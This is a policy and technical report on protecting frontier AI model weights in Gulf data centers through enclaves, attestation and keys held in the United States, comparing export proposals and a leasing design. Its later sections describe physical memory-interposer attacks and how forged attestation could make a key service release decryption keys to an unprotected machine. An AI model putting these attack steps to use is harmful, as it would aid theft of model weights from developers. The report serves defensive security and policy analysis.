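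### Enclaves as reassurance, and as a way to test models

Egan and IFP both recommend confidential computing to reassure foreign governments that an American cloud company, or the US government acting through it, cannot read their data, rather than to protect model weights. The same hardware can serve both purposes, but the requirements differ because an Emirati ministry must be convinced that its data is protected, while Anthropic must be convinced that Claude's weights are. A program could therefore fund enclaves to protect foreign governments' data without anyone checking whether they were also being used to protect weights.

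IFP's proposal on testing is closer to the Gulf scheme. Foreign governments may not trust what American companies say about their models, so IFP suggests giving those governments tools to test the models themselves. With confidential computing, officials could run a closed American model on their own premises without gaining access to its weights. IFP cites Google's Distributed Cloud as an existing service that limits access to weights in this way. A commercial service would need the same protection on a much larger scale and for far longer than testing would.

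### Outside verifiers

Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper published in July, would rely on independent inspectors. The firm wrote it after a meeting in Washington of about 100 people from government, industry and other fields. It argues that data centers under US export licenses should produce continuous evidence that they are following the rules, which qualified outsiders would then check. The inspections would cover six areas:

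- the security of the building, hardware and network
- the identity of customers and what they do with the machines
- staff, including possible insider threats
- ownership and foreign influence
- the supply chain, from purchase to disposal
- monitoring and reporting

Riskier projects would face stricter requirements. An outside security consultant would fully oversee a very large or state-backed project, while a small one might only have to submit compliance statements. The firm would apply these principles through individual licenses, the exports program or a new federal rule. It estimates that an operator starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months and spend less than a tenth of the project's total cost of ownership. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering.

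Alvarez & Marsal says that confidential computing and attestation strengthen all six areas of the plan, but that technology cannot replace human accountability and independent oversight. Enclaves can stop a cloud company from reading its customers' data, but the company still has to decide who may use its machines and make sure they use them properly. Reading customers' inputs and outputs to check this would defeat the purpose of confidentiality. The alternative is to monitor patterns of activity without seeing the content, a method the firm considers only partly developed.

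The white paper describes protecting model weights from theft as a problem the field has not yet solved, whether the thief copies the file or distills the model. The firm's six areas include controls on trained weights, but as part of preventing diversion. The firm's comments to Commerce on the exports program, which Alvarez & Marsal (2026) summarized on its website, also recommended protections for trained models. Inspectors can check that an operator follows its own rules for handling weights, but they cannot stop an operator from passing every inspection and then copying the file, or a government from ordering the operator to do so.

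Alvarez & Marsal discloses a commercial interest in the result and asks readers to take it into account. The firm is the Commerce-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, and members of its team helped design G42's compliance system at a previous firm. In the white paper, it presents both projects as evidence that its approach works and recommends making outside consultants like itself a permanent part of the system. It leaves questions such as accreditation and conflicts of interest for others to settle.

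The two examples show that operators can run powerful machines under strict conditions. KAUST's supercomputer was the fastest in the Middle East in June 2026, and its license required controls on AI models, screening of uses, and rules for handling data. Neither example shows that the conditions would have stopped a determined thief. G42's case also shows that such arrangements are fragile. Alvarez & Marsal reports that BIS had cited G42's system as a model for future licenses, but BIS exempted G42 from needing a license in the same month the white paper appeared.

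### Should enclaves be compulsory?

AI companies already have a reason to protect their weights, and they could require enclaves in their contracts with Gulf data centers on their own. The case for a government requirement depends on whether they would do enough without one. IAPS argues that they probably would not, because a company does not suffer all the harm from a breach. If a foreign government steals a model, the theft also damages national security and other companies, and the people affected had no say in how well the developer protected the model.

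IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, also gives a reason to decide early. Building security into a data center is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes not an option. The Gulf's largest sites are still under construction. IFP similarly argues that a sudden change in export rules could delay projects and raise their costs, while companies that already met a reasonable standard would face less risk.

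The best reason to wait is that the technology is immature. IAPS itself warns that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. It wants governments to fund research on defenses. A requirement written now might commit operators to hardware with known weaknesses and lead officials to approve sites they would otherwise have refused.

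IAPS proposes that NIST and other agencies develop a security standard for AI data centers in stages, from current good practice to protection against the most capable states. Governments could then refer to the standard in their export requirements. The standard would be a practical way to introduce enclaves, because it could require them once they had passed adequate tests. IAPS does suggest using export licenses as leverage, but to discourage data centers from buying Chinese components.

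Members of Congress have concentrated on chips and customers. Alvarez & Marsal describes hardware location as the core of the Chip Security Act. According to IFP, the GAIN AI Act included a license exception for American companies that followed security measures similar to those in BIS's program for data centers, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control statute to the remote use of chips. A bill that required location verification would at least establish that Congress can demand security features in exported chips, but it would not protect a model running on a chip that remained in its authorized location.

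### What the AI companies want

The companies that own the model weights have been more specific about the hardware. But their statements are mostly about protecting models in general, and it was Jang who connected them to exports.

In May 2024, OpenAI asked for model weights that only authorized GPUs could decrypt. This is close to the Gulf scheme, because stolen weights would be useless on unauthorized machines. Someone would still have to decide which machines to authorize, and under the Gulf scheme that decision would be made in the United States.

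Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published the same month, called for confidential computing on Google's TPU chips. It went further in saying that, at roughly RAND's SL5, people should generally have no access to the weights, even if several of them act together. This rule would protect a model from Google's own staff as well as from outsiders. In a foreign data center with the same protection, the model's security would not depend on the administrators' honesty.

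Anthropic set out its position in a June 2025 design guide, written with Pattern Labs, that repeats RAND's recommendation of confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. A regulator turning the guide into a rule would have to decide whether to accept its fallback of attaching an ordinary GPU to a CPU's enclave. Accepting it would allow more kinds of hardware but weaken protection.

These statements show that the developers want the technology, but not that they want the US government to require it. A company might welcome enclaves as a product but oppose a law requiring them.

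### The proposals compared

The table includes RAND's 2024 advice and OpenAI's request for comparison, though neither was a proposal for export policy.

| Proposal | Main threat | Measures | Who controls the keys? | Compulsory? | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang | Theft of weights by local operators or states | Enclaves in GPUs and other AI chips | Not specified | No, one factor in choosing exports | Any in the exports program |
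| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Diversion to China, misuse and theft | Security standards, limits on Chinese customers, reporting | Not specified | Yes, as terms of a deal | Mainly the Gulf |
| Egan | Chinese access, theft, and loss of the US lead | Security standards, customer checks, chip tracking | Not specified | Yes, through agreements with governments | UAE and Saudi Arabia, with other terms for four more countries |
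| IFP | Diversion and misuse of chips, theft of weights | Security plans, audits, records, and location verification where risk is high | Not specified | Only within the exports program | Any, with stricter terms for high-risk countries |
| Alvarez & Marsal | Diversion, misuse and unauthorized access | Outside verification, supported by enclaves | Not specified | Yes, through licenses or a new rule | Any, according to risk |
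| RAND | Theft of weights, including by states | Enclaves with protection against physical attack | The key stays inside the enclave | No, advice to companies | None named |
| OpenAI | Theft of weights | GPUs that can decrypt weights themselves | Only authorized GPUs can decrypt | No | None named |

Leaving out the details about keys could expose the model weights. If Commerce required enclaves at a Gulf site but did not say where the key server had to be, an operator could put it in the same building as the GPUs. This would be convenient and would keep the service running if the connection to the United States failed, but the host government could then seize the key server along with everything else. If that server was poorly protected, the government could take the key and decrypt the stored weights without breaking into an enclave.

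## How would enclaves, attestation and keys held in the United States work together?

A server in the Gulf would report what it was running, and a key service in the United States would check the report and send the decryption key if the server passed. Permission to use the key could also expire, for example after 24 hours, unless the server passed the check again.

The detailed steps mostly follow the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in 2025. The expiry is an addition, because their procedure ends once the enclave has the key.

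### From California to Abu Dhabi

The developer encrypts the finished weights with a random key, then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights are useless without the random key, so the operator can keep them in ordinary storage at the Gulf site. A thief could still copy the file and wait for someone to leak the key or break the encryption. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key.

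The site also needs a program that loads the weights and answers requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer it. The loader runs inside the enclave and can communicate only with ordinary programs outside it on the same machine, through a fixed channel. The operator runs those programs, which fetch the encrypted weights and pass messages to and from the internet.

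The developer has to be sure that the loader will not send decrypted weights out through that channel. Reading the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The developer and the operator can each build the loader and compare the results. If the files match, the developer adds the file's digital fingerprint to the key service's approved list.

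When the operator switches on the server, each layer of software checks the signature on the next layer before running it. The CPU then creates a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the operator never has, and records the fingerprint of the software that starts inside it. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then agree on secret keys for encrypting the traffic between the CPU and GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025).

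Attestation comes next, and the CPU and the GPUs each sign their own reports. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU derives a second key from it to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates connects that second key to Nvidia's root certificate, the one that vouches for all the others. To check a GPU, a verifier does the following:

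- It checks the certificate chain against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate.
- It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
- It checks the signature on the GPU's report.
- It compares the fingerprints in the report with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.

Gu and colleagues describe a process in which the verifier runs in the virtual machine that uses the GPU. In the Gulf scheme, the same evidence would go to the key service in the United States.

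These checks show that a GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, but not that it is one of the GPUs the developer approved. Because each GPU has its own identity, the key service could also keep a list of individual approved chips and refuse all others. An approved server would still pass if someone moved it to another building or country. Confirming its location would take inspections or the separate location checks that some proposals recommend.

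Before requesting the key that decrypts the model weights, the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and puts the public key in its signed report. Once the key service has verified the report, it uses that public key to encrypt the weights key. Only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt the reply, so the operator can relay it without being able to read it.

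Finally, the enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU, and writes them to a shared area of memory. The GPU reads them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. The model can then start answering requests.

### What each step depends on

Under this scheme, the developer has to trust the chip makers, the people who build the loader, and the people who run the key service, but does not have to trust the operator.

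| Step | Chip makers' signing keys | Software build | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | Not used | The encryption software works and leaves no readable copy behind | Thieves may copy the encrypted file |
| Start the server | Only the manufacturer can sign firmware | The loader matches the source code that reviewers read | The operator may deliver the software, but changes alter its fingerprint |
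| Attest | Nobody has stolen a key that signs reports | The approved fingerprint belongs to a safe version | The operator may carry reports, but cannot reuse an old one |
| Release the key | The certificates are still valid | The key service checks reports correctly | The enclave can tell the real key service from an impostor |
| Decrypt and run | The GPU receiving the weights is the one that attested | The loader outputs nothing except the model's responses | Outsiders may watch the encrypted traffic |
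| Renew | Nobody has stolen a key since the last check | The loader erases the weights when permission expires | The link to the United States works at least once in each period |

The signing keys matter most, because a thief who had one could use an ordinary computer to write a false attestation report describing a secure enclave. The key service would then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. A system with Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs depends on the signing keys of two manufacturers. Revoking a stolen signing key prevents it from being used to obtain more decryption keys but does not recover those already released.

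If someone finds a flaw in an old version of the loader, the key service has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise the operator could start the old version and exploit the flaw, a method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The key service also has to refuse keys to any enclave running in debug mode, which lets outsiders observe what the program is doing.

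The design relies least on the network. The operator controls every cable into the building, so the design assumes that the operator can read, delay or block any message. Encryption keeps the operator from reading the messages' contents, but nothing in the enclave can stop the operator from disconnecting it. Nertney and Mandakolathur therefore exclude denial of service from the threats that Nvidia's system addresses.

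### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and only one fits the Gulf proposals well.

The most convenient place to keep the keys is the cloud provider's own key service, under the developer's account. The service may already support enclaves, but the provider could bypass its rules for releasing keys. An attacker who took over the developer's account could also change those rules and decrypt the weights. If the provider also runs the Gulf site, this arrangement again requires trusting the site's operator.

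The key service could also run inside the enclave itself, which would meet RAND's condition on keys. But if the enclave were in a Gulf data center, nobody in the United States would have a key to withhold.

The remaining option is a server that the developer owns, which could be in the United States. The developer would have to build it securely, connect it to the Gulf over an outside network, and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that protecting the keys and checking the reports are both difficult to engineer. The developer could run this server in an enclave too, which would hide the master key from its own staff. It would still have to send the key for the weights to the Gulf, so this would only partly meet RAND's condition.

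Keeping the keys in the United States also increases the risk from insiders there, because anyone who can edit the list of approved programs can add a malicious one and have the key sent to it. The developer needs to restrict who can change the list and log every key release. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

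### What current chips encrypt

On the Nvidia GPUs that most large data centers use, confidential computing encrypts weights on their way to the GPU but leaves them unencrypted in its main memory. Supporters often say that weights stay encrypted during processing, which is inaccurate for these GPUs. Jang, for example, told the Commerce Department that weights "remain encrypted even while being processed".

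That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to HBM but do not encrypt its contents. The GPU reads the weights from HBM every time it runs the model, and Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting them there would slow the GPU too much.

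The access controls are still useful. In confidential mode, hardware firewalls prevent the CPU and other GPUs from reading the protected region. Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by trying, from the host machine, to read the H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 0.02% returned other values. They asked Nvidia to explain what the remaining 1,042 readable registers do.

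| Nvidia hardware | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
| Blackwell (B200) | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs in one enclave | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Encrypted | Does not apply, since each enclave has one GPU | Encrypted on the way to and from separate memory chips |
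| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted across 72 GPUs | Unclear |

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds HBM encryption, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But when Asad and Grunseid list what the system encrypts, they name the links between chips and the channel that carries commands, and they found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU. The technical descriptions therefore support Jain and colleagues.

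The RTX PRO 6000, by contrast, has its memory chips outside the processor's package, where someone could more easily reach the wires. According to Nvidia's release notes, it encrypts traffic to and from that memory. Nvidia can therefore encrypt GPU memory traffic in some designs, though the B200 has to move data much faster.

VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, part of Nvidia's newest generation, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Access controls alone would fit that description, so it doesn't establish whether the contents of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are encrypted.

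Less is clear about AMD's and Google's AI chips. AMD's established enclave technology protects virtual machines on its CPUs, but that doesn't show whether its GPUs are protected. Google DeepMind called for TPUs with confidential computing in 2024, which doesn't establish whether current TPUs have it. Before approving either company's chips for this scheme, officials would need to know whether each link and each kind of memory is protected.

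Some data outside the protected region also remains visible on Nvidia's system. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the content of commands but left details such as their status readable by the host, and that the time taken by some transfers revealed their approximate size. They could not fully inspect how CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for running programs on GPUs, transfers model weights. Asad and Grunseid provide some reassurance about large transfers on the B200. When they copied 8.25 GiB (about 9 GB) from a GPU, a similar amount passed through the decryption software.

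The common claim would not be literally true even if GPU memory were changed, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. A more accurate claim is that the weights are encrypted outside the chip's package and protected by access controls inside it. The remaining risk comes from people who can open the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that probing HBM would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip, but Nvidia's system is not designed to prevent it.

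### If the AI chip has no enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to carry out their fallback of attaching an ordinary AI chip to a CPU's enclave.

In one version, the CPU or the software that manages virtual machines allows only the enclave to use the AI chip. Engineers can reserve certain CPU cores for this purpose and set up areas of memory where the enclave can put data that only the AI chip can read. In the other version, the enclave is an entire virtual machine with the AI chip assigned to it. This is simpler, but the enclave includes a full operating system, which gives attackers more software to exploit.

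The weak point in both versions is the unencrypted traffic between the two chips. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed a model just by recording such traffic. The fallback is a poor fit for a Gulf data center, because the operator could attach a recording device to the connection. It could be reasonable in a building the developer controls, where the main worry is a hacker or a careless administrator.

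### How much performance the enclaves cost

On current hardware, enclaves slow well-configured inference by a few percent, but poorly configured software can lose more than a third of its speed.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the most detailed tests. They ran the same work with confidential mode on and off, using one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. With it on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, produced about 1.5% less text per second on four GPUs and about 3% less on eight. They had tuned the software and used fairly long answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the loss rose to about 14%.

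The software made a larger difference than the hardware. In confidential mode, a small model on a single GPU lost 34% to 39% of its speed with a standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. This was mainly because the GPU had to wait while each new token went back to the CPU. A different, larger model lost almost no speed in most tests with a modified version that removed the wait. An operator who switched on confidential mode without adjusting the software might wrongly conclude that enclaves were too slow.

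Older hardware gave broadly similar results. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, and the losses shrank when more requests were processed together or inputs were longer. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell with the Qwen 3.5 model, though it has a commercial interest in the result.

In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when a server kept changing models. They used one H100 to serve three models of seven or eight billion parameters, loading each when requests for it arrived. The server handled 45% to 70% more requests with confidential mode off, so turning it on cut capacity by roughly 31% to 41%. Capacity fell mainly because encrypted models took longer to load.

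This matters less for a site that loads one large model and leaves it running. Asad and Grunseid measured loading speeds of 3.5 GB per second with encryption and 51.6 GB per second without it. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of a 1 TB model at those speeds, the transfer would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The extra half minute is trivial for a server that then runs for weeks, but a serious burden for one that changes models every few minutes.

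Protection slows training more, because the GPUs exchange much more data. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. They did not test workloads spread over several servers, the time needed for attestation, or whether the security worked. Their figures therefore apply only to the slowdown while running on one server, and a site with thousands of servers would need its own tests.

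A 3% loss at a site with 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to leaving 3,000 of them idle. That is a substantial expense, but probably tolerable for a developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### How many copies would one site hold?

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, has 1,000 GB (1 TB) of weights. If each GPU has 180 GB of memory, roughly as much as a B200, storing the weights takes at least six GPUs, since five would hold only 900 GB.

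Six GPUs would leave only 80 GB for everything else, including the temporary data for each user's conversation. An operator would more likely use all eight GPUs in a standard server, which together have 1,440 GB. That leaves 440 GB, which is not enough for a second copy. A site with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 such servers, so it could hold 12,500 full copies of the model. On the same assumptions, the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025 could hold 4,375 copies.

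Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would shrink them to 500 GB, so each server could hold two copies and the site could hold 25,000.

The older H100 would make the arrangement harder. Eight H100s with 80 GB each hold only 640 GB, so the one-byte version of the model would have to run across two servers. Nvidia's confidential mode for several H100s covers a single server and leaves traffic between its GPUs unencrypted. A Blackwell server avoids both problems for a model of this size, but a model much larger than 1.4 TB would need more than one server.

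Each of those servers is another place where someone could steal the model, and more servers mean more technicians, repairs and discarded parts. The key service can at least treat each server separately and withhold keys from any that looks suspicious.

### A key that expires after 24 hours

A server does not need the key once it has decrypted the weights, so refusing to send the key again would not stop machines that are already running. The developer could stop them with an expiring permission, or lease. The loader would have to erase the weights and shut down unless it received a new signed permission before the old one expired. It would also need a clock that the operator could not stop or set back.

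Petrie and colleagues propose a similar scheme using a special security processor that manufacturers would add to AI chips. The processor could block certain computations without a current license, or stop a chip that had missed a required update, such as one due every three months. Without such a processor, enforcement depends on the loader and the enclave around it.

With a 24-hour lease, a site with 12,500 servers would need at least 12,500 renewals a day, or about one every seven seconds if the operator spread them evenly. Each renewal would include fresh reports on a server's processors and its eight GPUs. An ordinary online service could handle that volume. Keeping the service secure and available at all times would be harder, and the need for constant availability conflicts with the advice to keep the key service offline. The developer could resolve this conflict by using one service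 for daily permissions and a separate one, usually offline, for the decryption key.

The effect of a network outage would depend on when servers renewed their leases. If each one waited until its lease was about to expire, an outage would stop about 520 servers an hour. A quarter of the site would be down after six hours, and all of it after a day. If each server instead renewed every 12 hours, it would always have at least 12 hours left. The site would then run normally for the first 12 hours of an outage, lose half its servers by the 18th hour, and stop completely after 24.

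Restarts would be a problem sooner. A GPU loses its session keys when it resets, and the server has to attest again and obtain the decryption key before it can reload the model. A server that crashed while the connection to the United States was down would stay offline until the connection returned, even if its lease had hours left. After a power cut at the site, none of the servers could restart without that connection.

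A longer lease would make the service more reliable but give a hostile host more time to run the model. If the UAE government seized the site just after a renewal, the servers could keep running the model for up to 24 hours under a one-day lease, or a week under a seven-day lease. A seizure would also be hard to distinguish from a broken cable at the key service, because the renewals might stop in both cases.

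### What the keys cannot control

Keys held in the United States let the developer decide which machines may start running the model and, if the keys are leased, which may keep running it. Once the key service approves a server in Abu Dhabi, however, the released key and the decrypted weights are both physically there.

The released key is easier to steal than the weights. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, while the weights in this example fill 1 TB and are spread over eight GPUs. Someone who extracted the key from a single enclave could decrypt the file in the site's storage without accessing the GPUs. The loader can reduce this risk by erasing the key as soon as it has loaded the model, but the weights must stay in GPU memory while the model runs.

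A lease works only on machines where the loader can still enforce it. If someone has already copied the weights, or has broken an enclave so that it keeps running the model past the deadline, refusing the next renewal will not end their access.

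## What have physical attacks on enclaves achieved so far?

Since 2024, academic researchers have broken the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing between about $10 and $1,000. One team then passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs with no protection. Nobody has publicly reported extracting a model's weights from a GPU enclave in commercial use. But under the Gulf scheme, the key service might send the decryption key to an unprotected machine if an attacker could forge the attestation, so the attacker would not need to break into the GPU.

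### A cheap device between processor and memory

The main physical attacks all exploit how a server's CPU uses its memory, which sits on removable modules. The CPU encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory, so someone who taps the connection should see only scrambled values. On servers, Intel's SGX enclaves protect individual programs, while its newer TDX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

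Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Some interposers only record traffic, while others interfere with it. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded memory traffic to learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. Estimates from that period put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one from secondhand equipment for less than $1,000.

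DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the older and newer generations of server memory.

| Attack | Enclaves broken | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 or DDR5 | Altering a chip on a memory module | About $10 | Power to corrupt or replay encrypted data and defeat attestation | Software fixes |
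| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Interposer, plus control of the server | About $50 | Contents of SGX memory, and a way past attestation on both | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Interposer, plus control of the server | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and secret keys from inside an AMD enclave | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
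| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the server | $159 in parts | A TDX machine's private memory, and forged TDX attestation | Both had advance notice |

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that worked without an interposer. It falsified the description of a memory module, which the server reads from a small chip on the module. A hostile host could then get around the processor's rules about who may use which part of memory. AMD's processors were more exposed than Intel's, according to heise online's article *BadRAM*. Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already checked for this kind of deception at startup, according to *Rogue Memory*, which reproduces the researchers' answers to common questions.

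The Belgian university KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says Intel and AMD have since introduced software fixes. Battering RAM, from the same group, bypassed those fixes with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and interferes only later. SecurityWeek put the interposer's cost at $50.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, that was enough to extract the key used to prove to a remote customer that an SGX enclave is genuine. Intel described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. The two attacks are therefore little evidence about the security of the new data centers in the Gulf, because servers built around Nvidia's latest GPUs use newer memory.

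### TEE.fail and DDRop

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues applied the WireTap team's method to DDR5 memory, testing Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a data center's operator normally does already. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) described the whole attack as taking three minutes.

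Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted a key that Intel trusts to certify the machine's attestation. With that key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer, even one without an enclave. On an AMD machine, they took signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from hostile software did not hide memory traffic from someone tapping the wires.

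The team also examined services that already relied on enclaves, including Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. Every server that validates Secret's transactions shares one master key, and the researchers showed that breaking a single server's enclave was enough to obtain it. A developer that used one key to protect the weights on thousands of Gulf servers would have the same weakness.

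The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) goes further because it changes what the processor reads. Its interposer makes the memory ignore some of the processor's updates, so the processor keeps using old data. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes and do the rest through software. The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the server's memory, which someone might notice, but DDRop's runs at full speed.

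On Intel TDX, the DDRop researchers read another virtual machine's private memory and then restored its original state, so the victim kept running with its attestation unchanged. They also started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and made it pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX has an optional stricter mode that would have prevented the first attack but not the second. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that no earlier interposer had tampered with an up-to-date TDX system, rather than just reading from it. The team demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's system, although DDRop also interfered with protected machines on AMD's.

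The DDRop paper lists several parties who might get the necessary access: data center insiders, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and a government or police force that compels the operator to cooperate. In the Gulf, the concern is that the host government could compel the operator in this way.

None of these five attacks involved Nvidia's own CPUs, which its Vera Rubin systems use instead of Intel's or AMD's. The results therefore don't show whether those systems are harder to break.

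### What the memory encryption leaves out

Server enclaves use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records enough traffic can compile a dictionary that matches encrypted values to known data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

DDRop exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can tell that the data it reads came from its own encryption, but not whether it is the latest version. This contradicts a common description of TDX. A month before DDRop, Asad and Grunseid, who measured the speed of B200 GPUs on a server with Intel processors, wrote that the hardware detects any replay of old memory. That claim is wrong, though the error doesn't affect their speed measurements.

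Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, had a stronger design that varied the encryption every time it wrote data and could detect replays. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted up to 1 TB for servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued this version, partly because of its performance.

### How a broken CPU enclave exposes a GPU

The key service in the United States can rely only on signed attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say a service provider must guarantee, among other things, that nobody can forge an attestation document. TEE.fail and DDRop both break that guarantee on Intel processors.

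An operator who extracted an attestation key from one Intel server could forge an attestation report that describes an approved enclave but lists the operator's own encryption key as the enclave's. If the key service accepted the report, the operator could read the service's reply and decrypt the stored weights without attacking a GPU.

The key service would also ask for a report from the GPU, which the operator can't forge with Intel's key. Chuang and colleagues got around this by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer. The report proved that a properly configured GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was attached to the machine making the request. The CPU enclave is supposed to confirm that connection, so the GPU report can't be relied on if the CPU report is false. The team used this method to pass Nvidia's check while running two applications without any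 enclave, one of them a front end for a language model.

With DDRop, the attacker would not need to steal an attestation key, because Intel's genuine hardware signs a report that contains a false fingerprint of the software. The report would pass if a key service checked its signature and certificates and compared the fingerprint with the approved list.

In either case, an operator needs only one server and could choose whichever was easiest to work on unobserved. Nobody has tried this against a frontier developer's key service, so the claim that it could be used to steal weights is an inference from the steps researchers have demonstrated. A well-designed service could make the attack harder, for example by accepting only particular CPUs paired with particular GPUs.

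The connection over which the two sides exchange reports has a separate problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in Germany, into a widely used method for combining attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer can verify a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one, because the check establishes what software is running but not which server is at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others. The designers of a key service for the Gulf would have to show that their system did not have the same flaw.

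### What researchers have done to GPUs

Research on GPUs is less advanced than research on CPUs, and most of it concerns GPUs without enclaves. The closest result to a theft of weights from an enclave is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered weights by observing encrypted CPU memory.

For an attacker with a laboratory, the obvious target is the model weights, which sit unencrypted in a data center GPU's high-bandwidth memory. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probes or a firmware bypass could recover the weights even in confidential mode, but they did not try it. They cite earlier work, TunnelS, in which a host with modified driver software copied the contents of GPU memory without interrupting the model. They also warn that another GPU on the same high-speed network might read a neighbor's memory or intercept its traffic, which the H100 leaves unencrypted.

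Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights across the GPU's memory in a secret order, so that a raw copy would be hard to reassemble. Tests with Llama and Qwen models showed almost no loss of speed. They say they aim to make theft more expensive, and the method does not protect against someone who takes over the software serving the model.

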